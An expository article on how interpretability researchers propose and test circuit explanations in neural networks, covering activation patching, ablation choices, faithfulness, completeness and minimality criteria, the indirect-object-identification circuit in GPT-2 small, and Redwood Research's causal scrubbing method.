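# How interpretability researchers propose and test circuit explanations in neural networks

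## What a circuit explanation claims and how it can be tested

A circuit explanation describes how certain parts of a neural network produce one particular behaviour. It specifies the parts, how they connect and what each one does. Circuit explanations are part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the internal workings of trained networks. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses, and researchers can rarely determine it by reading the weights.

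*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea of a circuit to work on image-recognition networks around 2020, which researchers then extended to language models. Throughout, researchers have both found and tested circuits by interfering with a network and watching its output, which makes it difficult to separate proposing an explanation from checking it. Whether the two can be separated depends first on what exactly the explanation claims.

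### The transformer as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A language model takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next.

Inside a transformer, each token of the text has its own long list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The list starts as an encoding of the token itself, the embedding. Every layer of the network then adds something to it, so at any depth it is a running sum:

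residual stream = embedding + outputs of all earlier layers

The components that add to each token's stream are attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head can move information from a name near the beginning of a sentence to the last word. The heads in a layer operate independently, and their outputs are added together. MLP layers process one token at a time and transform what its stream already holds. Barez and colleagues associate them with the recall of facts, among other things. After the last layer, the network converts the final sum into logits.

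The running sum makes the network easy to draw as a graph in which each component is a node. Every component adds to the sum, and all later components take their input from it, so an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model often studied by interpretability researchers, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP layer. Its 144 heads and 12 MLP layers are joined by roughly 32,000 edges, according to *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automated circuit search. The number is that large because each head has three separate inputs. Researchers choose how finely to divide the network. Some studies use whole layers as nodes, while others use single neurons or "features", which are directions in the network's activity that a second network has learned to pick out.

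A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The main difficulty is determining what "responsible" means.

### Localization and interpretation

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up network that illustrates the two parts of a circuit explanation. The network uses only two components to complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize".

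Localization identifies the parts and connections involved, here the head, the neuron and the edge between them. An interpretation describes what they compute, for example that the head copies the previous word and the neuron recognises the pair. Researchers can have a localization without an interpretation. If an experimenter disables the head and "Prize" disappears from the output, the head evidently matters, but the result does not show what it computes. The head might copy the word "Nobel", or it might only signal that some capitalised word came before.

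Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, and illustrate it with an example from neuroscience. Silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch stops its song at once, yet finches with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream, so the loss of song is weaker evidence of what the region itself does than it seems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues propose stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where an intervention should have effects and which quantities it should leave unchanged.

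Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out and a metric. A common metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Researchers then propose candidate circuits or interpretations, select one, and check it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline in which interpretation is iterative. Researchers guess at a component's function, design an experiment to test that guess, revise it, and repeat these steps until they are satisfied with the explanation. Published papers rarely show this process and usually give only the final description. Sharkey and colleagues also criticize the field for commonly mistaking hypotheses for conclusions.

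### Patching and ablation

The basic experiment is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter first runs the model on a counterfactual prompt, "The Louvre is in", and stores the output of every component. The experimenter then runs the model on the clean Colosseum prompt, but replaces the output of a single component, such as one MLP layer, with its stored value from the Louvre run. The rest of the network computes as usual. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The experimenter repeats this for every component of interest.

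Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, give the measured quantity its name from the theory of causation, the indirect effect. With m for the metric, x for the prompt, z for the component's output and z′ for the value put in its place:

indirect effect = m(x) − m(x, with z set to z′)

The choice of counterfactual prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre sentence picks out components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence picks out those that handle the language. The experiment can't identify components that handle information shared by the original and counterfactual prompts, such as the fact that the answer is a place. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the counterfactual largely defines the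 task.

Patching can also go the other way, inserting clean values into a run on the counterfactual prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising, and they call the version described above noising. The two can give different results. In the "Nobel Peace" network, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron's output alone is sufficient to bring back "Prize", because the neuron's stored value already reflects the head's effect on it.

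Researchers test a whole circuit by replacing the output of every component outside it with some other value. Replacing a component's output to remove the information it carries is called ablation, and there are several kinds.

- Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the usual average of an output as a sort of constant, and zeroing gave them noisy results.
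- Mean ablation puts in the component's average output over some reference set of prompts. This deletes what varies across the set and preserves what stays constant.
- Resampling ablation puts in the component's output on another prompt, which makes it the same operation as patching with a counterfactual.

The choice of ablation can change which edges belong to a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program to output the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One of its edges carries only token positions, which are the same in every text. Zero ablation destroys that information and breaks the computation, so the edge counts as part of the circuit. But resampling ablation replaces the positions with identical ones from another text, which changes nothing, so the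 edge is left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation is part of the definition of the task.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proposes that 67 attention heads are behind a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. To test this, the experimenters kept these heads and the late MLP layers and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. When the replacement values were averages over ordinary text, the behaviour disappeared, and the margin in favour of the right answer fell from +1.13 nats (a unit of log probability) to −0.79. The paper attributes much of this result to the choice of replacement values, so the drop alone is not enough reason to reject the circuit.

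### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit and first applied them to one they had traced by hand in GPT-2 small. Let M be the full network and C the circuit. F(C) is the metric averaged over the prompts with everything outside C ablated, and C ∖ K is the circuit without the parts in K.

A toy network with three components, A, B and D, illustrates the criteria. The network's output is max(A, B) + D. On the prompts being studied, A and B each output 3 and D outputs 1. Any ablated component outputs 0. The network simplifies an example by Wang and colleagues, in which two identical sub-circuits run in parallel and either is sufficient on its own.

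| Components left running | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B, D | 4 |
| A, D | 4 |
| B, D | 4 |
| A, B | 3 |
| A alone, or B alone | 3 |
| D alone | 1 |
| none | 0 |

**Faithfulness** requires the circuit on its own to perform like the full network, so this quantity should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

For the circuit {A, D} it is |4 − 4| = 0. The circuit recovers 4 of 4 and is perfectly faithful. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues use a ratio, in which ∅ is the network with every component ablated:

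faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

On this scale {A, D} scores 1 and {D} scores 0.25. Both formulas use averages, which can hide errors on individual prompts. If a circuit gives 6 on one prompt and 2 on the next, while the network gives 4 on both, their means match even though the circuit is wrong on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found that results for published circuits vary widely between individual prompts, and they recommend looking at the worst cases as well.

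**Completeness** requires the circuit and the network to go on behaving alike when the same parts go missing from both. For every subset K of C, this quantity should be small:

|F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)|

Here {A, D} fails, even though it reproduces the network's output perfectly, because it omits B, which can replace A. If K = {A}, the circuit has only D left and gives 1, while the network still has B and gives 4. The score is 3, out of a possible 4.

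Redundancy of this kind also misleads the search for circuits. Removing A or B alone from the full toy network leaves the output at 4, while removing D alone lowers it to 3, so only D, the smallest contributor, appears to matter. If everything is ablated first and components are restored one at a time, all three show up, because A or B alone brings the output to 3 and D alone brings it to 1. If the network computed min(A, B) + D instead, removal would reveal A and B, but restoring either alone would have no effect. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the max case an OR gate and the min case an AND gate. They note that most search methods rely on removal. Such methods tend to keep at most one branch of an OR gate, and the usual preference for small circuits gives no reason to look for the other. Chen and colleagues therefore combine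 removal with restoration.

Testing completeness takes a lot of computation. A circuit with 30 parts has more than a billion subsets, so researchers test only a sample, which may miss a subset that would show the circuit is incomplete. Partly for this reason, other researchers use "completeness" for a single, simpler test, in which they remove the whole circuit from the network and measure how much of the behaviour is left. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses the word this way, with 0 as the perfect score. This test is the case K = C of the full criterion. (The case where K is empty is faithfulness.) In the toy network, it shows that {A, D} is incomplete, since B alone still gives 3. But {A, D} passes in the min version, where B alone gives 0, even though {A, D} on its own recovers only 1 of 4. Barez and colleagues use "completeness" more loosely, for how much of the behaviour the identified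 parts account for. Two papers that report a complete circuit may therefore be based on quite different experiments.

**Minimality** guards against padding. The full network is always a faithful and complete circuit of itself, which explains nothing. Wang and colleagues therefore require that every part v of the circuit make a difference under some condition. For each v there should be a set K of other circuit parts for which this quantity is large:

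|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

The circuit {A, B, D} is the whole toy network, so it passes the first two criteria automatically. It also passes the third, which requires each part to matter under some condition. Removing A when nothing else has been removed (K empty) leaves the output at 4, but removing A when B is already gone (K = {B}) lowers it from 4 to 1, for a score of 3. B passes by symmetry, and D passes with K empty and a score of 1. A stricter rule, that every part must matter when all the others are present, would exclude both A and B.

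Heimersheim and Nanda note that many studies do not claim minimality. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues account for size by having each method produce circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and measuring the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. A method therefore scores higher if its small circuits are already faithful.

All three criteria concern localization. Someone could swap the descriptions of A and D, or invent new ones, without changing any of the numbers above. Testing an interpretation therefore requires separate predictions. Barez and colleagues suggest showing people the explanation, having them predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs, and measuring how much more accurate they are than people who had no explanation.

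### Three kinds of separation

Researchers can separate testing a circuit from proposing it by testing it later. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, in which researchers usually change one component at a time to get ideas, from confirmatory patching, in which they test a fixed hypothesis by changing many components at once over a wider range of prompts. But a later test isn't necessarily independent. If a researcher picks the most faithful of a hundred candidate circuits and then reports its faithfulness on the same prompts, they are only repeating the measurement they used to choose it.

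Researchers can also separate the test from the proposal by using prompts, interventions or metrics that played no part in it. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* tests whether its groups of heads still perform the same function on prompts that weren't used to choose them. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers often validate a description with a different method from the one used to propose it, and treat disagreement between the two as a refutation. However, the result of Miller and colleagues implies that such failures can be hard to interpret. If the ablation and the prompts partly define the task, new ones may test a slightly different claim from the one the researcher made, and a failure could mean either that the circuit was wrong or that the claim being tested had changed.

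An explanation can also be checked by another team, a program, or a model that was not involved in proposing it. In the benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, participants develop their methods on public prompts and upload the circuits they find, which are then scored on a private test set. For one task, the private set contains names and objects absent from the public data. The benchmark therefore changes both the judge and the evidence, but a check can change just one of them. A second laboratory that reruns the original code on the original prompts changes only the judge, while a researcher working alone who sets aside half of the prompts at the outset for testing changes only the evidence.

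## Indirect object identification in GPT-2, a circuit traced by hand

GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink, so Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They manually traced the attention heads that perform it, and Miller and colleagues describe this circuit as the most studied in a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, can recite the circuit from memory.

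### The task and the metric

A model can solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues set out to show that GPT-2 small does something similar. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them at random with first names, places and objects. Their metric is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the prompts.

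The metric compares only the two names, Mary and John. The model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and much of the rest must go to words other than these. The circuit therefore has to explain how the model chooses between the two names, but not why it predicts a name at all.

The counterfactual prompts, which Wang and colleagues call ABC prompts, use the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They ablate a head by replacing its output with its average over ABC prompts from the same template, which preserves information about the grammar but removes information about the repeated name. An early version of the study used averages over IOI prompts instead. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so those averages still indicated repetition, and ablating the heads that detect it seemed to have very little effect.

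### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component in the network, so it shows that the head matters but not which components use its output. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which measures the direct influence of one head (the sender) on a chosen receiver. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and on the matching ABC prompt, and store the output of every head.
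2. Run the IOI prompt again with the sender's output set to its ABC value and every other head frozen at its IOI value. The MLP layers compute as usual.
3. Record the receiver's value in this run. With the other heads frozen, the change can have reached the receiver only directly or through MLP layers.
4. Run the IOI prompt a last time with the receiver set to the recorded value, let everything after it compute normally, and measure the logit difference.

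They averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits, or one of another head's three inputs, which are the query, the keys and the values. At each token, a head assigns attention weights that add up to 1 to that token and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. The query comes from the token receiving the information, the keys come from the tokens that could supply it, and together they set the weights. The values are the information that moves.

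### From the answer back to the repeated name

Wang and colleagues started at the output by testing how each attention head at the last token directly affected the logits. Patching heads 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

The three heads that lowered it put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. This suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to, which the team tested in two ways. First, across 500 prompts, the more attention a head paid to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Second, the team took the residual stream at a name and passed it through the head's weights as if the head attended to nothing else. The name was among the top five logits in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. The team called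 these heads name movers. The two heads with the opposite effect also attend to names but lower their logits, perhaps to hedge against confident mistakes, so the team called them negative name movers.

The name movers' queries were the next receiver. Four heads turned out to influence them, and patching all four shifted the name movers' attention from Mary towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) and asked what information they pass on. By patching in their outputs from altered prompts, they separated the repeated name itself from the position where it first occurred. The results nearly fit a simple sum:

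logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 if the information is original and −1 if it is inverted, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. When both were inverted, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The two coefficients were fitted to these same six measurements, so the good fit summarises the data and isn't a successful prediction.

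Working backwards from the S-inhibition heads, the team found the heads that detect the repetition and guessed that these heads supply the position information. Patching them from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads. Patching them from prompts with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The guess thus passed something close to the two-sided test that Hu and colleagues recommend.

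| Class | Heads | Active at | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | copy "John" onto the next token |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | find the copy left by the previous token heads and send the same signal |
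| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | replace the name movers when these are ablated |

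The evidence for these functions is uneven. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers thoroughly, but they list several checks on the duplicate token and induction heads that they skipped for lack of time. They also left the MLP layers running in nearly every experiment. When they removed all but the first, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the MLP layers contribute to the task in a way the explanation does not cover.

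### The backup heads

Most classes contain several similar heads, and Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any. They expected the behaviour to collapse when they ablated all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those heads ablated, they found other heads now writing the right name to the output. They added eight of these to the circuit, choosing heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a rule they call arbitrary. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they had counted 28 heads in total, compared with 26 in the final circuit.

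This experiment began as a check on the circuit, but it led the team to propose eight more heads, almost a third of the circuit's total. The team gave the eight a common label because of what they do after the ablation. In the intact network, only four of them closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and one attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The team suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had caused the model to develop spare heads.

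Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different interpretation. Removing a component gives a single measurement, which cannot distinguish a head that switches on in an emergency from one that responds to the component all the time. They therefore vary the upstream signal by degrees. In their notation, λ = 1 is the normal signal, λ = 0 removes the contrast between two opposite prompts, and λ = −1 puts in the signal of the opposite prompt. They then fit a straight line to the downstream head's contribution:

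contribution = own + γλ

A backup head that switched on only when the signal was lost would show a flat response that rose once the signal was gone. A straight line with negative γ means that the head also counteracts the signal in the intact network, and that ablation only removes this opposition. Ahmad and colleagues' intervention can reach ten heads in the IOI circuit, and seven of them follow a straight line with negative γ. Wang and colleagues had seen a hint of this when negative name mover 10.7 began to favour the right name after the name movers were removed. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, Wang and colleagues found the right heads, but "backup" misdescribes at least some of what those heads do.

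### The original scores

When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside the circuit, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The circuit therefore recovers 87% of the full model's logit difference, the faithfulness figure that later papers usually quote. For comparison, they also built a simpler circuit without the backup heads, the negative name movers and three of the early heads. With these 13 heads, the logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The smaller circuit is more faithful by this measure, although it omits half of the original circuit's heads.

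The completeness test was supposed to distinguish the 26-head circuit from the simpler one. It removes the same heads from a circuit and the full model, then compares the results. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, which the team sampled in three ways. Removing ten random subsets, or one class of heads at a time, gave small discrepancies for the 26-head circuit and clearly larger ones for the simpler circuit. The team then used a greedy algorithm to search for bad cases. At each step, it draws ten of the remaining heads at random and removes the one whose removal changes the circuit's output most. The worst subset gave a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference (the match with the faithfulness score is a coincidence). Under this search, the 26-head circuit did about as badly as the simpler one. The subsets it found mix heads from several classes, such as 9.9,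 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and the team could not say what the circuit was missing.

To test minimality, they looked for a set of other heads whose removal made each head matter. Usually the rest of the head's own class was enough, but some heads needed a more carefully chosen set. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, for instance, removing 8.10 lowers the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 changed the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's score. Once the other two name movers were gone, removing name mover 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. The criterion uses the absolute size of the change, so 9.6 passed even though removing a head that copies the right name should lower the score.

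Both tests involve a search over subsets, and a better search makes completeness harder to pass and minimality easier. Completeness has to hold for every subset, so a weak search can miss failures. Wang and colleagues would have judged their circuit complete if they had stopped before running the greedy algorithm. Minimality needs only one favourable subset per head, so a longer search is more likely to find one. The classes that guided both searches came from the team's own interpretation, so the choice of tests depended partly on the explanation being tested.

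The minimality results are odd too, because they give the intact circuit a logit difference of 2.62, or 74% of the full model's, while the faithfulness result implies 3.10, or 87%. Different samples of prompts may explain the gap.

The team also predicted that if the model picks the name that occurs only once, repeating that name should cause errors. When they put a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the prompt, the model ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra text alone was not the cause. This supports the general account of duplicate detection. However, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that when the rest of the model is ablated, the circuit does much better on such prompts than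 the full model. This success is a product of the test, because the ablation cuts off S-inhibition head 8.6's input from everything but the second "John", whereas in the intact network the head splits its attention between the two repeated names.

### Measuring the 87% again

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test with changes to its details. Wang and colleagues had specified which heads feed into which, but their test ablated whole heads, so heads inside the circuit could still affect each other through connections that the explanation leaves out. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges instead, which fits the stated circuit better, the median score rose well above 100%. The circuit now favored the right name by a larger margin than the full model did, and it exceeded the model by more than it had fallen short in the original test. Ablating heads at every token position,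 instead of only where the circuit excludes them, lowered the score.

The order of the names also affects the score. "John and Mary … John gave a drink to" (BABA, where A is the right answer) consistently scores higher than "Mary and John … John gave a drink to" (ABBA). The score also rises steadily with the number of ABC prompts in each average. The original study used around seven per template, and about four are enough to reproduce the 87%. An average over so few prompts still contains traces of particular wrong names, which may push the model towards them.

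The circuit's score also depends on how the results are averaged across prompts. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average by the full model's, which here gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 137.5%, the mean of 75% and 200%. This second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real prompts. The middle half of the per-prompt scores can span 50 percentage points, and a few scores are in the tens of thousands of percent.

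Two later studies re-measured the same circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of ablation, including one that replaces each output with a constant trained to preserve the model's predictions. Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the original paper, applied a stricter test called causal scrubbing. It follows individual paths through the network and replaces the values on every path outside the hypothesis with values from prompts that use other names.

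| Measured by | What replaces the parts outside the circuit | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | averages over a few ABC prompts | 87% |
| Zhang and colleagues | averages | 96% |
| Zhang and colleagues | trained constants | 91% |
| Zhang and colleagues | values from one ABC prompt | 64% |
| Variengien | values from another prompt, on every path outside the circuit, with all MLP layers allowed | 50% |
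| Variengien | the same, with only direct connections between the circuit's heads | 22% |

(Zhang and colleagues first subtract what remains when everything is ablated, so their figures are not exactly comparable with the others.)

The choice of ablation is part of the task, so none of these figures is the single correct one. Miller and colleagues point out that with a different test, the original team might have included different edges and so described a different algorithm.

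A faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence if the people who proposed the circuit also chose how to measure it, even in good faith. There is little sign that Wang and colleagues picked a flattering test, since averaging over more prompts would have raised their score. The greater problem is that they used ABC prompts both to find the circuit and to test it, so neither stage could detect anything in the computation that stays the same between IOI and ABC prompts. They also required only that the gap be "small", without saying how small. Formal statistical tests of this circuit came later.

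After re-testing the explanation, Variengien concluded that it was worse than the faithfulness score had led him to think, but not so bad that he would strongly question the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, but that many other paths matter that nobody can describe briefly. This is a reasonable defence of the circuit as a summary, though it is harder to reconcile with a claim to have found all the parts the model uses.

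### Mistakes and smaller circuits

Faithfulness scores on this task mostly reflect prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly, because it gets fewer than 1% wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked at the mistakes separately. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly but reproduced only 15% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit gave the correct name, so it cannot explain why the model failed.

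They then searched for omitted heads that would bring the errors back, and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 prompts they had set aside. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Part of the missing computation involves the object in the sentence, which has no role in the three-step rule about repeated names. When they replaced the information that the added heads take from the object word with information from "snack", the circuit again predicted the right name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

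In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how few heads are enough to determine the model's answer. They took pairs of prompts that repeat different names and copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token from one prompt to the other. A set of heads passed if the model switched to the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Three heads were enough in GPT-2 small. This doesn't contradict the count of 26, since the rest of the network can still compute the answer that the three heads pass on. But two heads were enough in each of five models with the same architecture, trained from different random starting points. The models were about equally accurate, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that a circuit found in one model will hold in another.

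He and colleagues also measured how often a search's own scores mislead. In ten training runs of another small model, Pythia-160m, they collected 855 claims that a circuit could work with one fewer head. All of these claims were false for every set of heads the search had proposed, but 151 of them (18%) looked true by the search's own estimates. A test that keeps drawing prompts until the evidence is strong enough accepted them in only 0.1% of its runs. The test's guarantee holds for any search method, as long as it counts only evidence gathered after a candidate is proposed.

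## Causal scrubbing, which derives its tests from the hypothesis

Wang and colleagues' score depended on their choices of which heads to remove from their circuit and what to replace them with. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), a series of posts from the nonprofit AI safety lab Redwood Research, describes a method that leaves fewer such choices to the researcher. The researcher writes down a precise hypothesis about how a network produces some behaviour. An algorithm then works out which activations (the outputs of components on particular inputs) should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. It swaps as many of them as it can at once and measures how much of the network's performance remains. The result depends on what each component is hypothesized to compute, so the method can test an interpretation as well as a localization.

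### From a hypothesis to a test

A hypothesis has three parts. The first is the network's computational graph, G, which here also includes the input and the metric, usually the loss (a measure of prediction error). The second is a simpler graph, I, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things that people can describe. The third is a mapping that pairs each node of I with its own node of G. Every edge in I must have a corresponding edge in G. Under the hypothesis, any node of G that isn't paired with a node of I is unimportant.

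Researchers may redraw G in any way that leaves its output the same on every input. If they have a guess f(x) about what an MLP layer computes, for example, they can split the layer into the guess and the error:

MLP(x) = f(x) + (MLP(x) − f(x))

Researchers can then propose that only the first term matters. The same method works for a single direction in a head's output, so a hypothesis can be about units smaller than a head or a layer.

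Redwood Research illustrates the method with a network that predicts a true-or-false label from three numbers. Under the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number exceeds 3, B computes whether the second does, and D computes whether at least one of them does. Component C and the third number don't matter. If this is right, on the input (5, 6, 7) the network could just as well use A's output from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 both exceed 3. The hypothesis needn't specify how A encodes this result.

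The algorithm starts from the output and works backwards. For each component, it draws a random input from the dataset that gives the same value at the matching node of I. That new input then becomes the reference for the components one step further back. Starting from (5, 6, 7) with the label "true", one run might go like this:

| Component | What the new input must match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
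| D | (5, 6, 7) on whether either of the first two numbers exceeds 3 (true) | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number exceeds 3 (true) | (4, 1, 9) |
| B | (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number exceeds 3 (false) | (9, 2, 6) |
| C | nothing | (1, 7, 2) |

A should depend only on the first number, so the algorithm keeps the 4 and takes A's other two numbers from another random input. For B it keeps only the 2. The network then computes D from these three outputs, and the algorithm compares the final prediction with the original label. D should still be true, even though none of the original numbers is left. The algorithm repeats this for many starting inputs and averages the loss.

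Suppose someone had wrongly described A as checking whether the first number is even. The algorithm could then replace an 8 with a 2, which would change A's output and sometimes make the final prediction wrong. The faithfulness score from the previous sections would be the same under either description.

Redwood Research chose to resample activations because researchers who call a component unimportant usually mean that its output carries no information relevant to the behaviour. Resampling removes that information but, unlike zero or mean ablation, preserves the output's usual size and spread. The main practical drawback is that each path through the network gets its own inputs, so in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

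### The parenthesis checker

The team first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A sequence such as "(())" is balanced because it has as many opening as closing parentheses and never closes one that it hasn't opened. The network makes almost no mistakes on random sequences. The team had already studied it by other means and had an explanation ready, which they divided into three claims:

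1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the two counts are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has stored the overall proportion of opening parentheses.
3. Head 2.1 gathers information from every position about whether the depth is negative there.

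The score is a percentage of the loss that separates the intact network from one whose answers bear no relation to the labels:

performance recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The original loss is 0.0003, and randomly shuffling the labels raises it to 4.30.

| Claims tested | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
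| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because each added claim permits more swaps. With all three claims, a single run can combine 51 different sequences. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one node that checks for balance scores 100%. A score therefore means little unless one knows how specific the hypothesis is.

The three claims capture something about the network, but much less than "72% of performance" suggests. About 26% of the sequences are balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57, compared with 1.22 for the network scrubbed under all three claims. That program would score 87% on Redwood Research's scale. This comparison makes the hypothesis look somewhat worse than it is, because the scrubbed network still gives confident answers and this loss penalises confident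 mistakes heavily. The scrubbed network classified 82% of sequences correctly, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time.

### Revising the account of induction heads

The second experiment concerned induction heads, which help a model continue a pattern it has already seen. If a text mentions "Dursley" and later reaches "Durs", the model should predict "ley". In the standard account, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about "urs" onto the "ley" that follows it. When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to the token carrying that information and copies that token, "ley", to the output. The induction head's queries and values should therefore come straight from the token embeddings, and its keys from the previous-token head.

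*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, tests this account on two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The team used passages of web text ending in tokens after which induction tends to help. The model's loss on these passages was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when only the induction heads received unrelated text. The scores below are percentages of that increase. The first three columns show the effect of scrubbing only the queries, keys or values, and the last shows the effect of scrubbing all three.

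| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revision 1: add the average effect of every first-layer head | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Revision 2: let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Revision 3: leave four first-layer heads intact for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Revision 4: treat three of those heads as if each attended only to its own token, and scrub the fourth again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

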